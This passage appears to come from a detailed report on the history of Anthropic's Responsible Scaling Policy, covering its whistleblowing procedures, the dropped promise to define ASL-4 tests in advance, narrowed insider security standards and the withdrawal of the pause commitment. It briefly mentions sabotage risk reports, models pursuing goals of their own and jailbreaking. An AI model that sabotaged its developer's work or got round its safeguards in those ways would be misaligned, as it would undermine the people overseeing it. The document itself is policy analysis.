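Anthropic did not define a "safety concern" either. A complaint that staff skipped a dangerous-capability test clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a complaint that an executive misled the board does, and a cautious person with money at stake could decide to say nothing. The word "discourage" gives some protection, since a clause vague enough to silence people about safety would arguably break the pledge. But the pledge covers agreements that Anthropic will impose or offer. For old agreements,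 former employees still rely mainly on McCandlish's comment and any individual release they obtained.

Anthropic does not credit outside critics for the clause. Its changelog entry for version 2.0 lists new accountability measures without mentioning employee agreements, and McCandlish said the practice changed on 1 June, before Habryka's post, though OpenAI's agreements were already notorious by then. Outside criticism probably had some influence, because the right to disclose the existence of a non-disparagement clause closely matches Habryka's complaint, and McCandlish had asked readers to "keep up the pressure".

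### How Anthropic handles a report

McCandlish had also pointed to an anonymous line for reporting violations of the policy. When a forum reader asked how it worked, an Anthropic employee tried it out. The employee had forgotten the name of the internal link, so they searched for it and then added some easier names. The link led to a two-page policy and an outside reporting platform, which staff could also use from a personal device or after leaving the company. Someone filing a report could upload documents and receive a random password for exchanging messages later. The employee added that they would first post in a suitable Slack channel, as people already did occasionally with minor concerns.

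Anthropic sets out the current procedure in version 3.4:

1. An employee reports a possible violation, anonymously or by name, and has more than one choice of recipient. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.
2. Anthropic promptly investigates and documents the report and its findings. If the report proves correct, the company takes corrective action in proportion to the problem.
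3. The board receives quarterly updates on reports, including those that the company could not substantiate.
4. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly notify the board. It may also tell the public, but does not have to.

Anthropic promises to protect anyone who reports a violation from retaliation. An anonymous channel cannot always conceal who made a report, because sometimes only one person could have known the facts. The employee who tested the reporting line acknowledged this problem and had no solution beyond the company's promise not to retaliate.

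The current procedure is stronger than the one in version 2.0, which named only the Responsible Scaling Officer as the ordinary recipient of reports. That officer also approves decisions to train and release models, so he might have had to investigate a complaint about his own decisions. He updated the board on substantial cases and general trends. The board now also hears about reports the company has rejected, so it is more likely to notice if investigators repeatedly dismiss staff reports of the same problem.

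The board may not be independent enough to handle every complaint. In 2024 the board member responsible for escalated reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A forum reader wanted a way to report to a director other than the Amodeis. The employee agreed that complaining to her about her brother might be uncomfortable, and offered to suggest another option. Another reader doubted that any director would give such a complaint a fair hearing, and was told that executives answer to a board whose majority the LTBT would appoint from late 2024. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could still satisfy the rule on board recipients by naming either Amodei.

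### Publication of the reporting policy

Anthropic had a reporting policy by May 2024 but did not publish it for more than a year and a half. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), part of the non-profit's project to grade AI companies on safety, included a space for companies with a private policy to explain why it was private. Anthropic gave no reason, but linked to its transparency page and wrote that it expected to share more "in the near future". Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), which assessed the survey answers, noted that the page did identify three main channels through which employees could report safety concerns.

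The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), founded in Berlin to support whistleblowers at AI companies, had been campaigning since July 2025 for the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic did so that December. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the publication and called Anthropic the first major AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

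That is generous, because AIWI's own campaign was five months old and, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts, California had recently passed SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers. Anthropic openly supported that law, but it had criticised the whistleblower protections in an earlier bill, SB 1047, while backing the bill overall. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

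AIWI called the policy "partial" because it covers only suspected violations of the RSP. Anthropic has other policies for other misconduct but had not published them. At that point, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went directly to the president, so the route to another director that the forum reader preferred apparently still did not exist.

Anthropic released an updated version of the policy internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The update added reporting channels, aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because so much of the RSP now depends on judgement. An employee may find it harder to decide whether a weak argument in a Risk Report breaks a rule than to tell that a test is three days late. Anthropic did not say that outside criticism had prompted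 these changes.

### The missing figures

Outsiders can now read the policy but cannot easily tell whether it works. In 2025 the campaign post *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* complained that no major AI company published data on the effectiveness or outcomes of its reporting system. AIWI has since asked Anthropic for regular figures on how staff use the system and what comes of their reports. Useful measures would include the number of reports, the share made anonymously, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who made them were. A high share of anonymous reports might mean that staff do not trust the company's promises.

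To show why this matters, AIWI cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented, the whistleblower had first reported internally. But about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had also gone to their employer first, so most victims of retaliation would probably have done the same even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The higher rate among retaliation cases still gives employees some reason to want evidence that an internal channel is safe.

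For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the outside organisation METR asked whether any Anthropic employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents it relied on. AIWI noted that Anthropic had informally shared information about use of its internal reporting system during the review, and wanted Anthropic to commit to sharing such information regularly.

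Anthropic had already promised something close to this in version 2.0, where it said it would "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance". The lapses it disclosed in October 2024 came from its own compliance review, so they are little evidence of what staff had reported. No regular series of disclosures has turned up. The governance section of version 3.4 does not repeat the promise and commits Anthropic to regular updates only for the board.

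No reply to AIWI's request has turned up either. Anthropic might reasonably worry that details of a few reports would identify the people who made them, but an annual count of reports received and upheld would be much less likely to do so. In 2024, a forum commenter suggested letting an outside auditor examine the reporting policy and publish a verdict. The annual third-party review of procedural compliance that Anthropic promises in version 3.4 could perhaps include such a check, but the company has not committed to publishing what the reviewers find about staff reports.

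## The dropped promise to define the next safety level in advance

A reviewer can only check Anthropic against the rules in force at the time, and the company can change those rules. In March 2025 it withdrew one of its original promises, which was to define ASL-4 before building a model that needed ASL-3. About seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the promise would have applied.

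### What version 1.0 promised

In 2023 Anthropic thought that safety levels written far ahead of the technology would almost certainly not last, so it defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3. It wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and to define each later level by the time it reached the one before.

A list of commitments in the same document was stricter and included a promise to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", meaning before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. According to the accompanying table, Anthropic had to define both the capabilities that would make a model ASL-4 and "warning sign" evaluations, tests meant to catch those capabilities early. The company expected ASL-3 to become relevant within a year or two, and it did so after twenty months.

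Anthropic made the promise because it wanted to have rules ready for its next model without writing every level at the start. Version 1.0 also required staff to test ASL-3 models for signs of ASL-4 during training, which they could hardly do if nobody had written the tests.

Critics valued having the next level defined in advance. Before a company trains a model, it doesn't know which tests the model will fail, so it has little reason to make them easy. Once it has paid for the training and planned a release, it knows what it would lose by setting a strict pass mark. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit in late 2023, Anthropic itself recommended that missing an RSP deadline should directly affect a company's ability to keep training models and ship products on time.

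One forum commenter, comparing the policy with OpenAI's, wrote that ASL-4 and above mattered most, and that until Anthropic defined ASL-4, its thresholds might as well be infinitely high. Another doubted that such a promise should count as a commitment to pause if the company could resume after meeting a fairly easy condition. Anthropic could have kept its promise with weak tests, but critics could then have read the tests and objected before a release depended on them.

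### How the promise changed

| Version | What Anthropic would define | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before training past the ASL-3 trigger |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Capability thresholds for ASL-4 | Before deploying a model that passes the ASL-3 thresholds |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Any further thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be too weak | In parallel with the upgrade |

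In version 2.0, Anthropic still promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy, though it warned that they might not cover every risk. But it had moved the deadline from training to deployment, and it now promised thresholds instead of evaluations. A threshold only describes an ability, so unless the evaluation that tests for it is also set in advance, staff can decide what counts as reaching the threshold after they have seen what the model can do.

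The changelog for version 2.0 did not mention the altered promise, but it did describe the wider move away from fixed tests. Anthropic said such tests could miss new risks and changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A promise to define the ASL-4 tests in advance made little sense after that, so Anthropic had arguably dropped that half of its promise by October 2024.

Version 2.1 supplied the missing thresholds. It added a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threshold, CBRN-4, which Anthropic defined as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The company also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. AI R&D-4 covers replacing an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covers dramatically accelerating AI progress.

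Anthropic said much less about the safeguards. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections against misuse and theft, and planned to explain them in a future update. AI R&D-5 would require at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described only as protection against states stealing the model's weights. The glossary had entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but not for ASL-4.

The same version ended the original promise. Anthropic would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. The broader wording in version 1.0 suggests that "define ASL-4" originally included the safeguards. If so, Anthropic had moved the deadline for describing them from before the first model that needed ASL-3 to before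 the first that needed ASL-4.

### Where Anthropic disclosed the change

Anthropic disclosed the removal in the changelog at the end of version 2.1, where it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment and gave its reasons.

Anthropic disclosed less on its updates page. In the entry for 31 March 2025, it described the revision as "minor updates" and listed the new weapons threshold, the split in the research threshold and the new commitment to review the list. It left out the earlier commitment that this last one replaced, and as of May 2026 the entry still did not mention the removal.

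It is less clear what the redline (a marked-up comparison of two versions) disclosed. Lovely later wrote that a redline linked from the updates page discussed the change, but the version lists Anthropic published in 2026 include a redline for version 2.2 and not for 2.1. Lovely may have found the explanation in the 2.2 redline, because Anthropic repeats old changelog entries in each new version, or Anthropic may have since removed a link. In either case, a reader had to open a PDF to learn that the promise was gone.

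Anthropic's rule was to publish a new version before it took effect and record the differences in a changelog. The company followed this rule in March 2025. The changelog for version 2.0 had covered only what it considered the most notable changes.

### Lovely's article and the replies

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. It also announced that the model did not need ASL-4.

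Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which Lovely published the same day, argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. By his reading, Anthropic had promised not to release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4, yet the current policy still did not define it. His reading was milder than the wording of version 1.0, which set the deadline during training.

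A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had redefined the safety levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards. The spokesperson said the company no longer had to define future levels in advance, and pointed to the old versions of the policy on Anthropic's website, which are listed with descriptions of major changes.

This account doesn't fit the changelog well. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote there that it had decided not to maintain a commitment to define the next level's evaluations, and it described that commitment in words close to those of version 1.0. The decision would have been unnecessary if the October 2024 revision had already ended the commitment.

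Lovely had also asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy "at any time" and cited the formal process for revisions, which includes board approval. That process requires several people to agree, but it has no minimum notice period, and nobody outside Anthropic's governance bodies has a say. The company also weakened a security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

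Lovely questioned how well the LTBT was working. *Time* had reported that the LTBT would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors. That does not show how many the LTBT had chosen. Lovely asked the company about it and had no reply when he published.

After publication, Anthropic contacted Lovely to say that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this to the article, but replied that version 1.0 had also promised warning-sign evaluations, which the current policy still lacked. He also corrected his account of the disclosure to mention the redline.

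Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team and says his comments are his own, made the same defence on the forums. He was replying to a writer who had repeated Lovely's charge in harsher terms and urged people not to work on AI capabilities at Anthropic. Hubinger called the claim that ASL-4 was undefined "false". He said the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 before release and described the tests in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

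The forum writer apologized and retracted the post, saying they had trusted Lovely's article and remembered the original promise as covering only thresholds. This conceded too much, because version 1.0 had also promised evaluations, and the writer had been right that the updates page did not mention the removal. Another reader asked where Anthropic had defined the ASL-4 standard itself, since a threshold means little without at least a rough idea of the safeguards it triggers. No answer to that question has been found.

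Hubinger was also wrong to call AI R&D-4 an ASL-4 threshold. Despite its number, it required only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had just put ASL-3 protections in place, so the next research threshold would add no new safeguards against misuse or theft. This worried one commenter, because a model at that level could supply an endless number of automated researchers. An Anthropic employee agreed that the terminology was confusing but denied that the company had dropped ASL-4.

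### Whether Anthropic's reasons answer the charges

Anthropic's main reason for ending the promise was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining evaluations for a whole level at once would add needless complexity. The thresholds in version 2.1 support this. CBRN-4 called for ASL-4 protections against misuse and theft, AI R&D-5 mentioned only the protections against theft, and AI R&D-4 did not call for ASL-4 protections.

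This is a good reason not to bundle thresholds for different kinds of risk, but it does not explain why Anthropic stopped promising to define the tests in advance. For each kind of risk, the company could have promised to define the next threshold and its tests before training a model that reached the current one. It had already numbered its weapons thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, so it evidently could put them in order.

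Anthropic has a fair technical defence against the charge that it broke a promise. The policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4 did not require it to have defined ASL-4 evaluations in advance. It had published the thresholds seven weeks earlier, which satisfied the weaker promise in version 2.0. It had also written and run tests for CBRN-4, according to Hubinger. But Anthropic did not describe those tests publicly until it released the model, so outsiders could not tell whether staff had settled on them before or after seeing what the model could do.

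A commenter under Lovely's article suggested another technical defence, that Anthropic may never have had to keep the promise because it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 passed the ASL-3 threshold. This defence is weaker, because the stricter wording in version 1.0 depended on whether a model triggered the tests and did not require a definite finding.

The more accurate charge is that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. The company had said from the start that it would revise the policy, but it had described those revisions as defining higher levels and correcting existing ones. Few readers in 2023 would have guessed that a revision could remove the duty to define the next level in advance. One commenter concluded that people could reasonably treat the policy as a provisional statement of intent, but not as a real promise.

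The charge of poor disclosure is partly right. Anthropic disclosed the removal in a plain sentence in the full document. But on the updates page, where it tells the public about changes, it announced the new commitment without mentioning that it had dropped the old one. No explanation for the omission has been found.

Anthropic's assessment of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggests why tests written in advance might have helped. In February 2026, the company decided that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that the level was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on them alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. A test written before training might well have been out of date by then, but Anthropic would have had to explain publicly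 why it was setting the test aside.

### What each side accepted

Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog that it had ended the commitment. It denied that it had left ASL-4 undefined and that it could change the policy at will. It does not appear to have replied publicly to Lovely's point about warning-sign evaluations. It also apparently never published the promised description of the ASL-4 safeguards, because the next version of the policy after May 2025 was 3.0, which dropped fixed future levels.

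Mowshowitz returned to the subject in his review of version 3.0, listing insufficient preparation for ASL-4 among Anthropic's failings. He wrote that breaking commitments openly was better than "silently changing the RSP right before a release".

Lovely did not withdraw the charge, but he soon considered the May 2025 security change a more significant retreat. In a forum reply that appears to be his, he called the ASL-4 change "small potatoes" compared with what other leading AI companies had done. He was more concerned that commitments are not worth much if a company can change them.

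## Security against insiders and state-backed theft

Lovely was more troubled by the May 2025 change about theft. On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic shortened the list of people it promised to protect its model weights from. Critics first asked whether the company had been breaking its own rule, then whether the rule covered staff at the cloud companies that host Claude, and whether any AI company could keep its weights from a determined government. The Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0 eventually agreed with the critics on the last question.

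### The people inside and outside the standard

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring, and can train away its refusals. The ASL-3 security standard commits the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In version 2.2, Anthropic listed the attackers it meant: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to exploit software flaws nobody else has found.

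To meet the standard, Anthropic has to model the threats, control and monitor access to the weights, secure the hardware and software it buys, and plan independent audits and tests by expert hackers. It expected this work to need roughly 5–10% of its employees. It must also document how a model will meet the criteria in a partner's environment, such as a cloud company's data centre. Under the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security and no interim measure gave the same assurance, Anthropic had to delete the weights, and it could not train an equally capable model until the standard was in place.

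Before May 2025, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access, not skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A junior engineer who can book an hour on such a system therefore counts as sophisticated. Anthropic still promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, such as an expert hacker in the accounts department who has no such access.

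Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two capability thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. For biological weapons, it thought amateurs were more likely to jailbreak the model (trick it into answering despite its safeguards) than to steal it. For automated AI research, it thought the main danger was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which protection against theft does little to prevent.

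The first reason is fairly convincing. An amateur who wants to make a pathogen probably can't recruit an Anthropic engineer, and could more easily try to get help through the chat window. The second is weaker, because a model that can do a researcher's job is also worth stealing.

### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected the day after the Claude Opus 4 release (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He doubted Anthropic's description of the change as minor, because the company had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights or how many people could get access to one. If the phrase covered everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might include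 a large share of the technical staff.

He also thought the exclusion undermined promises that Anthropic had left in place. Organised criminals often break into a company by hacking an employee and using their access. If Anthropic isn't robust against the employee, it is hard to see how it can be highly protected against a gang that has taken over the employee's laptop. The old rule also gave staff an easy way to check on the company, since a security-minded engineer could ask how hard it would be to steal the weights. Under the new rule, discovering that it would be easy no longer shows a violation.

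Greenblatt had some sympathy for Anthropic's argument about biological weapons, but he pointed out that thieves might steal a model for commercial reasons and spread it widely, and that people would get better at drawing dangerous abilities out of it. He had much less sympathy for the argument about AI research. ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model between the ASL-3 thresholds and the next ones, and the next research threshold was so high that, by his estimate, Anthropic might not need better security until AI was speeding up its research about fivefold. A careless or hostile rival that stole such a model could make very fast progress. He thought the lower research threshold, automating an entry-level researcher, should trigger ASL-4 security.

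Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic might have been out of compliance with its own policy until 14 May. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. Anthropic may have fallen short of that requirement if the measures it had ready met only the new standard, and it had little reason to change the standard a week before release if they already met the old one. Greenblatt listed innocent explanations too. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or a late security review might have exposed a gap that it then covered. It might also have decided only after changing the rule that the model needed ASL-3. He hoped this was not the case, because it would have left about a week for the decision and the release.

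Anthropic presented the protections as a precaution. In its announcement, it said that it had foreseen that it might need them when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that the policy let it apply a higher standard before it was sure a model required it. In the accompanying report, it added that it wanted to be ready early and expected to refine the measures. These statements don't answer the question about compliance, because Anthropic's uncertainty was enough to make the full standard apply. Anthropic also had months of warning, which makes a change in the final week harder to explain.

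Greenblatt asked how many employees the exclusion covered, what had prompted it, why Anthropic believed it had remained in compliance, and why it thought theft mattered so little for AI research. He did not think the episode was very dangerous in itself, and he thought other companies' security commitments were worse. We found no reply from Anthropic staff to his questions.

Nine months later, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal post published alongside version 3.0, partly answered him, though it was not written as a reply. Karnofsky wrote that people had been confused about what "ASL-3" security was meant to achieve. Some believed that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available. Others believed that Anthropic was not trying to stop sophisticated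 insiders at all. Karnofsky thought the company probably met this easier goal even without its egress bandwidth controls, which had been a main focus of the ASL-3 work. These controls limit how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a set of weights.

The demanding interpretation is close to the text in force before 14 May, which excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. If that goal was unachievable, Anthropic probably could not have complied with the old text for long, and version 2.2 made the easier interpretation official. This is the best available evidence for Greenblatt's suspicion, but it is not proof, because Karnofsky did not connect the confusion to the May revision and the company could still have relied on temporary measures.

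Karnofsky thought the standard's overall effect on security was mixed. It had pushed the company to expand its security work faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights. He welcomed the expansion but worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would also help against other threats.

### Staff at the cloud providers

Anthropic runs Claude partly in other companies' data centres. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this arrangement breached the standard. He published the argument some months after version 2.2 took effect, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. Stein-Perlman had raised the problem publicly at least two months earlier, and Habryka had sent Anthropic an early version of his argument.

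Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude is available in so many of these companies' cloud regions, he argued, that copies of the weights must be in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team could alter access logs or redirect traffic, and would have almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude. Protecting a computer's memory from someone with that access is extremely hard. Anthropic had itself published a paper on the protections that data centres would need, but Habryka said most of them were not yet standard practice.

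He objected that Anthropic had promised robustness against a class of attacker without making an exception for members of that class who were unlikely to attack. He thought an attack was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%. He also did not think Anthropic was reckless to use their data centres.

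Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, created an account to reply. He thanked Habryka for holding the company accountable and wrote that it applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether Clinton was therefore confident that no cloud partner could extract the weights, even with an executive's approval, and said that this would settle the matter. Clinton answered by email that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

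These two answers are compatible, but together they are much less reassuring than the first alone. Anthropic may well apply the same standard in every data centre, but if the standard isn't meant to stop the attacker in question, applying it everywhere does not show that the weights are safe from that attacker.

Karnofsky also replied, writing that the threat was outside the policy's scope. He understood "insiders" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access, citing a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He thought this was a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. At the current level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about lone terrorists and small groups, and he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was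 enough to contain that threat.

Habryka said that none of the five to fifteen people he had asked, many with some background in computer security, had read "insiders" this way. They had taken the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, while he thought Karnofsky's meaning would include two or three thousand. Another commenter searched *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites in the policy, and found that it almost always used employees as its example of an insider threat, although one passage seemed to allow for insiders who were not employees.

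Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to model weights. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic's definition referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre manager clearly has. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why the text was worded differently.

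That concession undid much of Karnofsky's first answer. If only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, then most data centre staff are not, and Anthropic still has to protect the weights from them. Karnofsky agreed that the standard covers attacks by partner employees who have physical access but no authorised access. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he wrote that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls, and that the judgement was not his to make.

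The dispute eventually turned to engineering, when a commenter defended the cloud companies by citing Amazon's Nitro System, hardware designed so that no Amazon employee can reach customer data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group had examined it and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have defeated a great many secure systems, and that Anthropic would be unlikely to have called for new protections if the existing ones were sufficient. He had inferred the weaknesses from public information and had not demonstrated an attack. NCC Group's finding is better evidence than anything he offered about a particular machine, but it applies only to Amazon.

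Anthropic therefore denied the breach. The text did cover the attackers Habryka had in mind, apart from those with authorised access, but nobody outside the company could check whether its protections would stop them. Habryka remained unconvinced and suggested that Anthropic openly exclude the major cloud providers, use another word for the people it meant, or at least define "insider" properly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. He added that such detailed wording was probably a mistake when nobody could be confident in advance which details would matter.

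Anthropic has never told outsiders much about these protections. In version 1.0, it promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND had published its report. The report came out in May 2024, but a participant in the forum discussion of version 2.0 complained that the list had never appeared. More recently, Anthropic included appendices on its protection levels and on model weight security in a Risk Report, along with another that it redacted completely.

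### Security against governments

Governments have far more time, money and skill than the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. Anthropic had deferred protection against them to ASL-4 security, which it tied to its next weapons threshold and the higher of its two research thresholds.

In comments on Karnofsky's 2026 post, Habryka recalled telling people online and at many events that Anthropic could not achieve such protection and would change the requirement before having to meet it. He argued that attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades, and that almost no large IT project has become robust against state attackers. He said that almost every Anthropic employee he spoke to dismissed the argument, and that many people told him he was bad at thinking about cybersecurity and should defer to Clinton, who they said believed the company was on track.

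This account relies on one man's memory of private conversations, and his report of Clinton's opinion is secondhand. He named Greenblatt as someone who could confirm how often he had complained about it, but that would not confirm what Anthropic's staff had answered. No public reply to it from Clinton or the company has turned up. But Karnofsky had already agreed with him on the substance in the post.

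Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He did not believe there was "a plausible path" to security against state-backed theft in that time unless the company paused AI development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. The second option might mean releasing models only in very limited settings. He thought neither would be a good idea for Anthropic while its competitors carried on.

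A commenter on Greenblatt's post had described what strong security might involve. A second, randomly chosen person would have to inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher wanted to do anything unusual with the weights. The offices and data centres would have no internet connection. Such rules would slow research badly, and a company could hardly keep to them while serving millions of customers from machines all over the world. Someone asked under Karnofsky's post whether the US government's use of Claude with classified information showed that such security was possible. Another commenter replied that the government's copy might be reasonably secure, but that Anthropic also kept the same weights in data centres connected to the internet, and could stop only by giving up its consumer product and nearly all of its income.

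RAND's report supports part of this. It describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and SL5 is meant to withstand their highest-priority operations. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Karnofsky quoted this, but it does not quite prove his point about ASL-4, because Anthropic had described ASL-4 security only as protection against state-level adversaries, which could mean either SL4 or SL5. Karnofsky was relying on his own judgement when he said that SL4 was also out of reach within two years, though he was well placed to make it.

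Karnofsky also described the requirement's effects inside the company. Work toward ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". Staff could gamble on drastic projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope not to need the standard soon. They knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would be extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then require a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

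This admission is serious because critics had worried since 2024 that a company which judges its own models would be tempted to find them safe, and a senior adviser on the policy was now describing that temptation from experience. He blamed the strictness of the requirement and concluded that Anthropic should relax it, but a critic could as easily conclude that someone other than Anthropic should judge the models.

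Karnofsky already thought in 2023, when he was promoting such policies and had not yet joined Anthropic, that security against states was unachievable if transformative AI arrived very soon. He supported asking for it anyway, because he expected companies to object to anything they could not do and hoped that an agreed goal would get work started, even if they later had to "figure something out". He had not expected people to treat the goals as hard promises by a single company that would be very difficult to revise. He took responsibility for having emphasised the security of model weights.

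### The standard after version 3.0

Version 3.4 of the policy keeps security against state-backed theft as a goal, but as a recommendation for the whole industry, at a level close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic no longer promises to stop its own progress if a model becomes dangerous enough to need more than ASL-3 security and that security isn't ready. Even if every company followed the recommendation, a state that made the theft a top priority might still succeed.

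If Karnofsky was right about the timetable, the old security requirement in effect required Anthropic to pause once any model crossed the ASL-4 thresholds within two years, unless the company changed the policy's text. Habryka had predicted that Anthropic would change it.

After Karnofsky's post, the two men no longer disagreed about feasibility. Habryka wrote "I told you so" but said his complaints about the company did not apply to Karnofsky, whom he had found clear and consistent. He still considered the episode serious evidence against Anthropic's ability to judge how hard a safety problem is. He argued that security is relatively well understood, so a company that was overconfident about it would probably do worse at judging whether a model has dangerous goals of its own.

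Habryka also thought the promise had misled people outside the company. Some had told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China would simply steal the weights, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. He thought several people in AI safety would have chosen different strategies if they had known otherwise. One commenter agreed that the commitment had been foolish, but had discussed the highest security level with funders and policy researchers and never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy as a reason to pursue it. Habryka answered that he meant people without a security background, including leaders in the effective altruism movement, and that hardly anyone in computer security had been fooled.

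In the 2025 discussion of Greenblatt's post, one participant expected Anthropic to miss any serious security requirement if AI advanced quickly, but thought a standard written in advance could still show the public what adequate security would look like. The recommendation in version 3.4 can serve that purpose because outsiders can measure Anthropic against it, although the company has not promised to meet it before training a more dangerous model.

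## The end of the commitment to pause alone

The requirement for security against governments was one of several that could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors continued. In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone if it could not meet these requirements. The policy now requires it to delay a model for safety reasons in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

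### What the company gave up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the text in force until then, opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That sentence made no exception for competition, so Anthropic would stop if it couldn't make its own models safe enough, even if every other company continued. Some readers had never believed it would. A participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called the company's presentation misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and they did not expect one.

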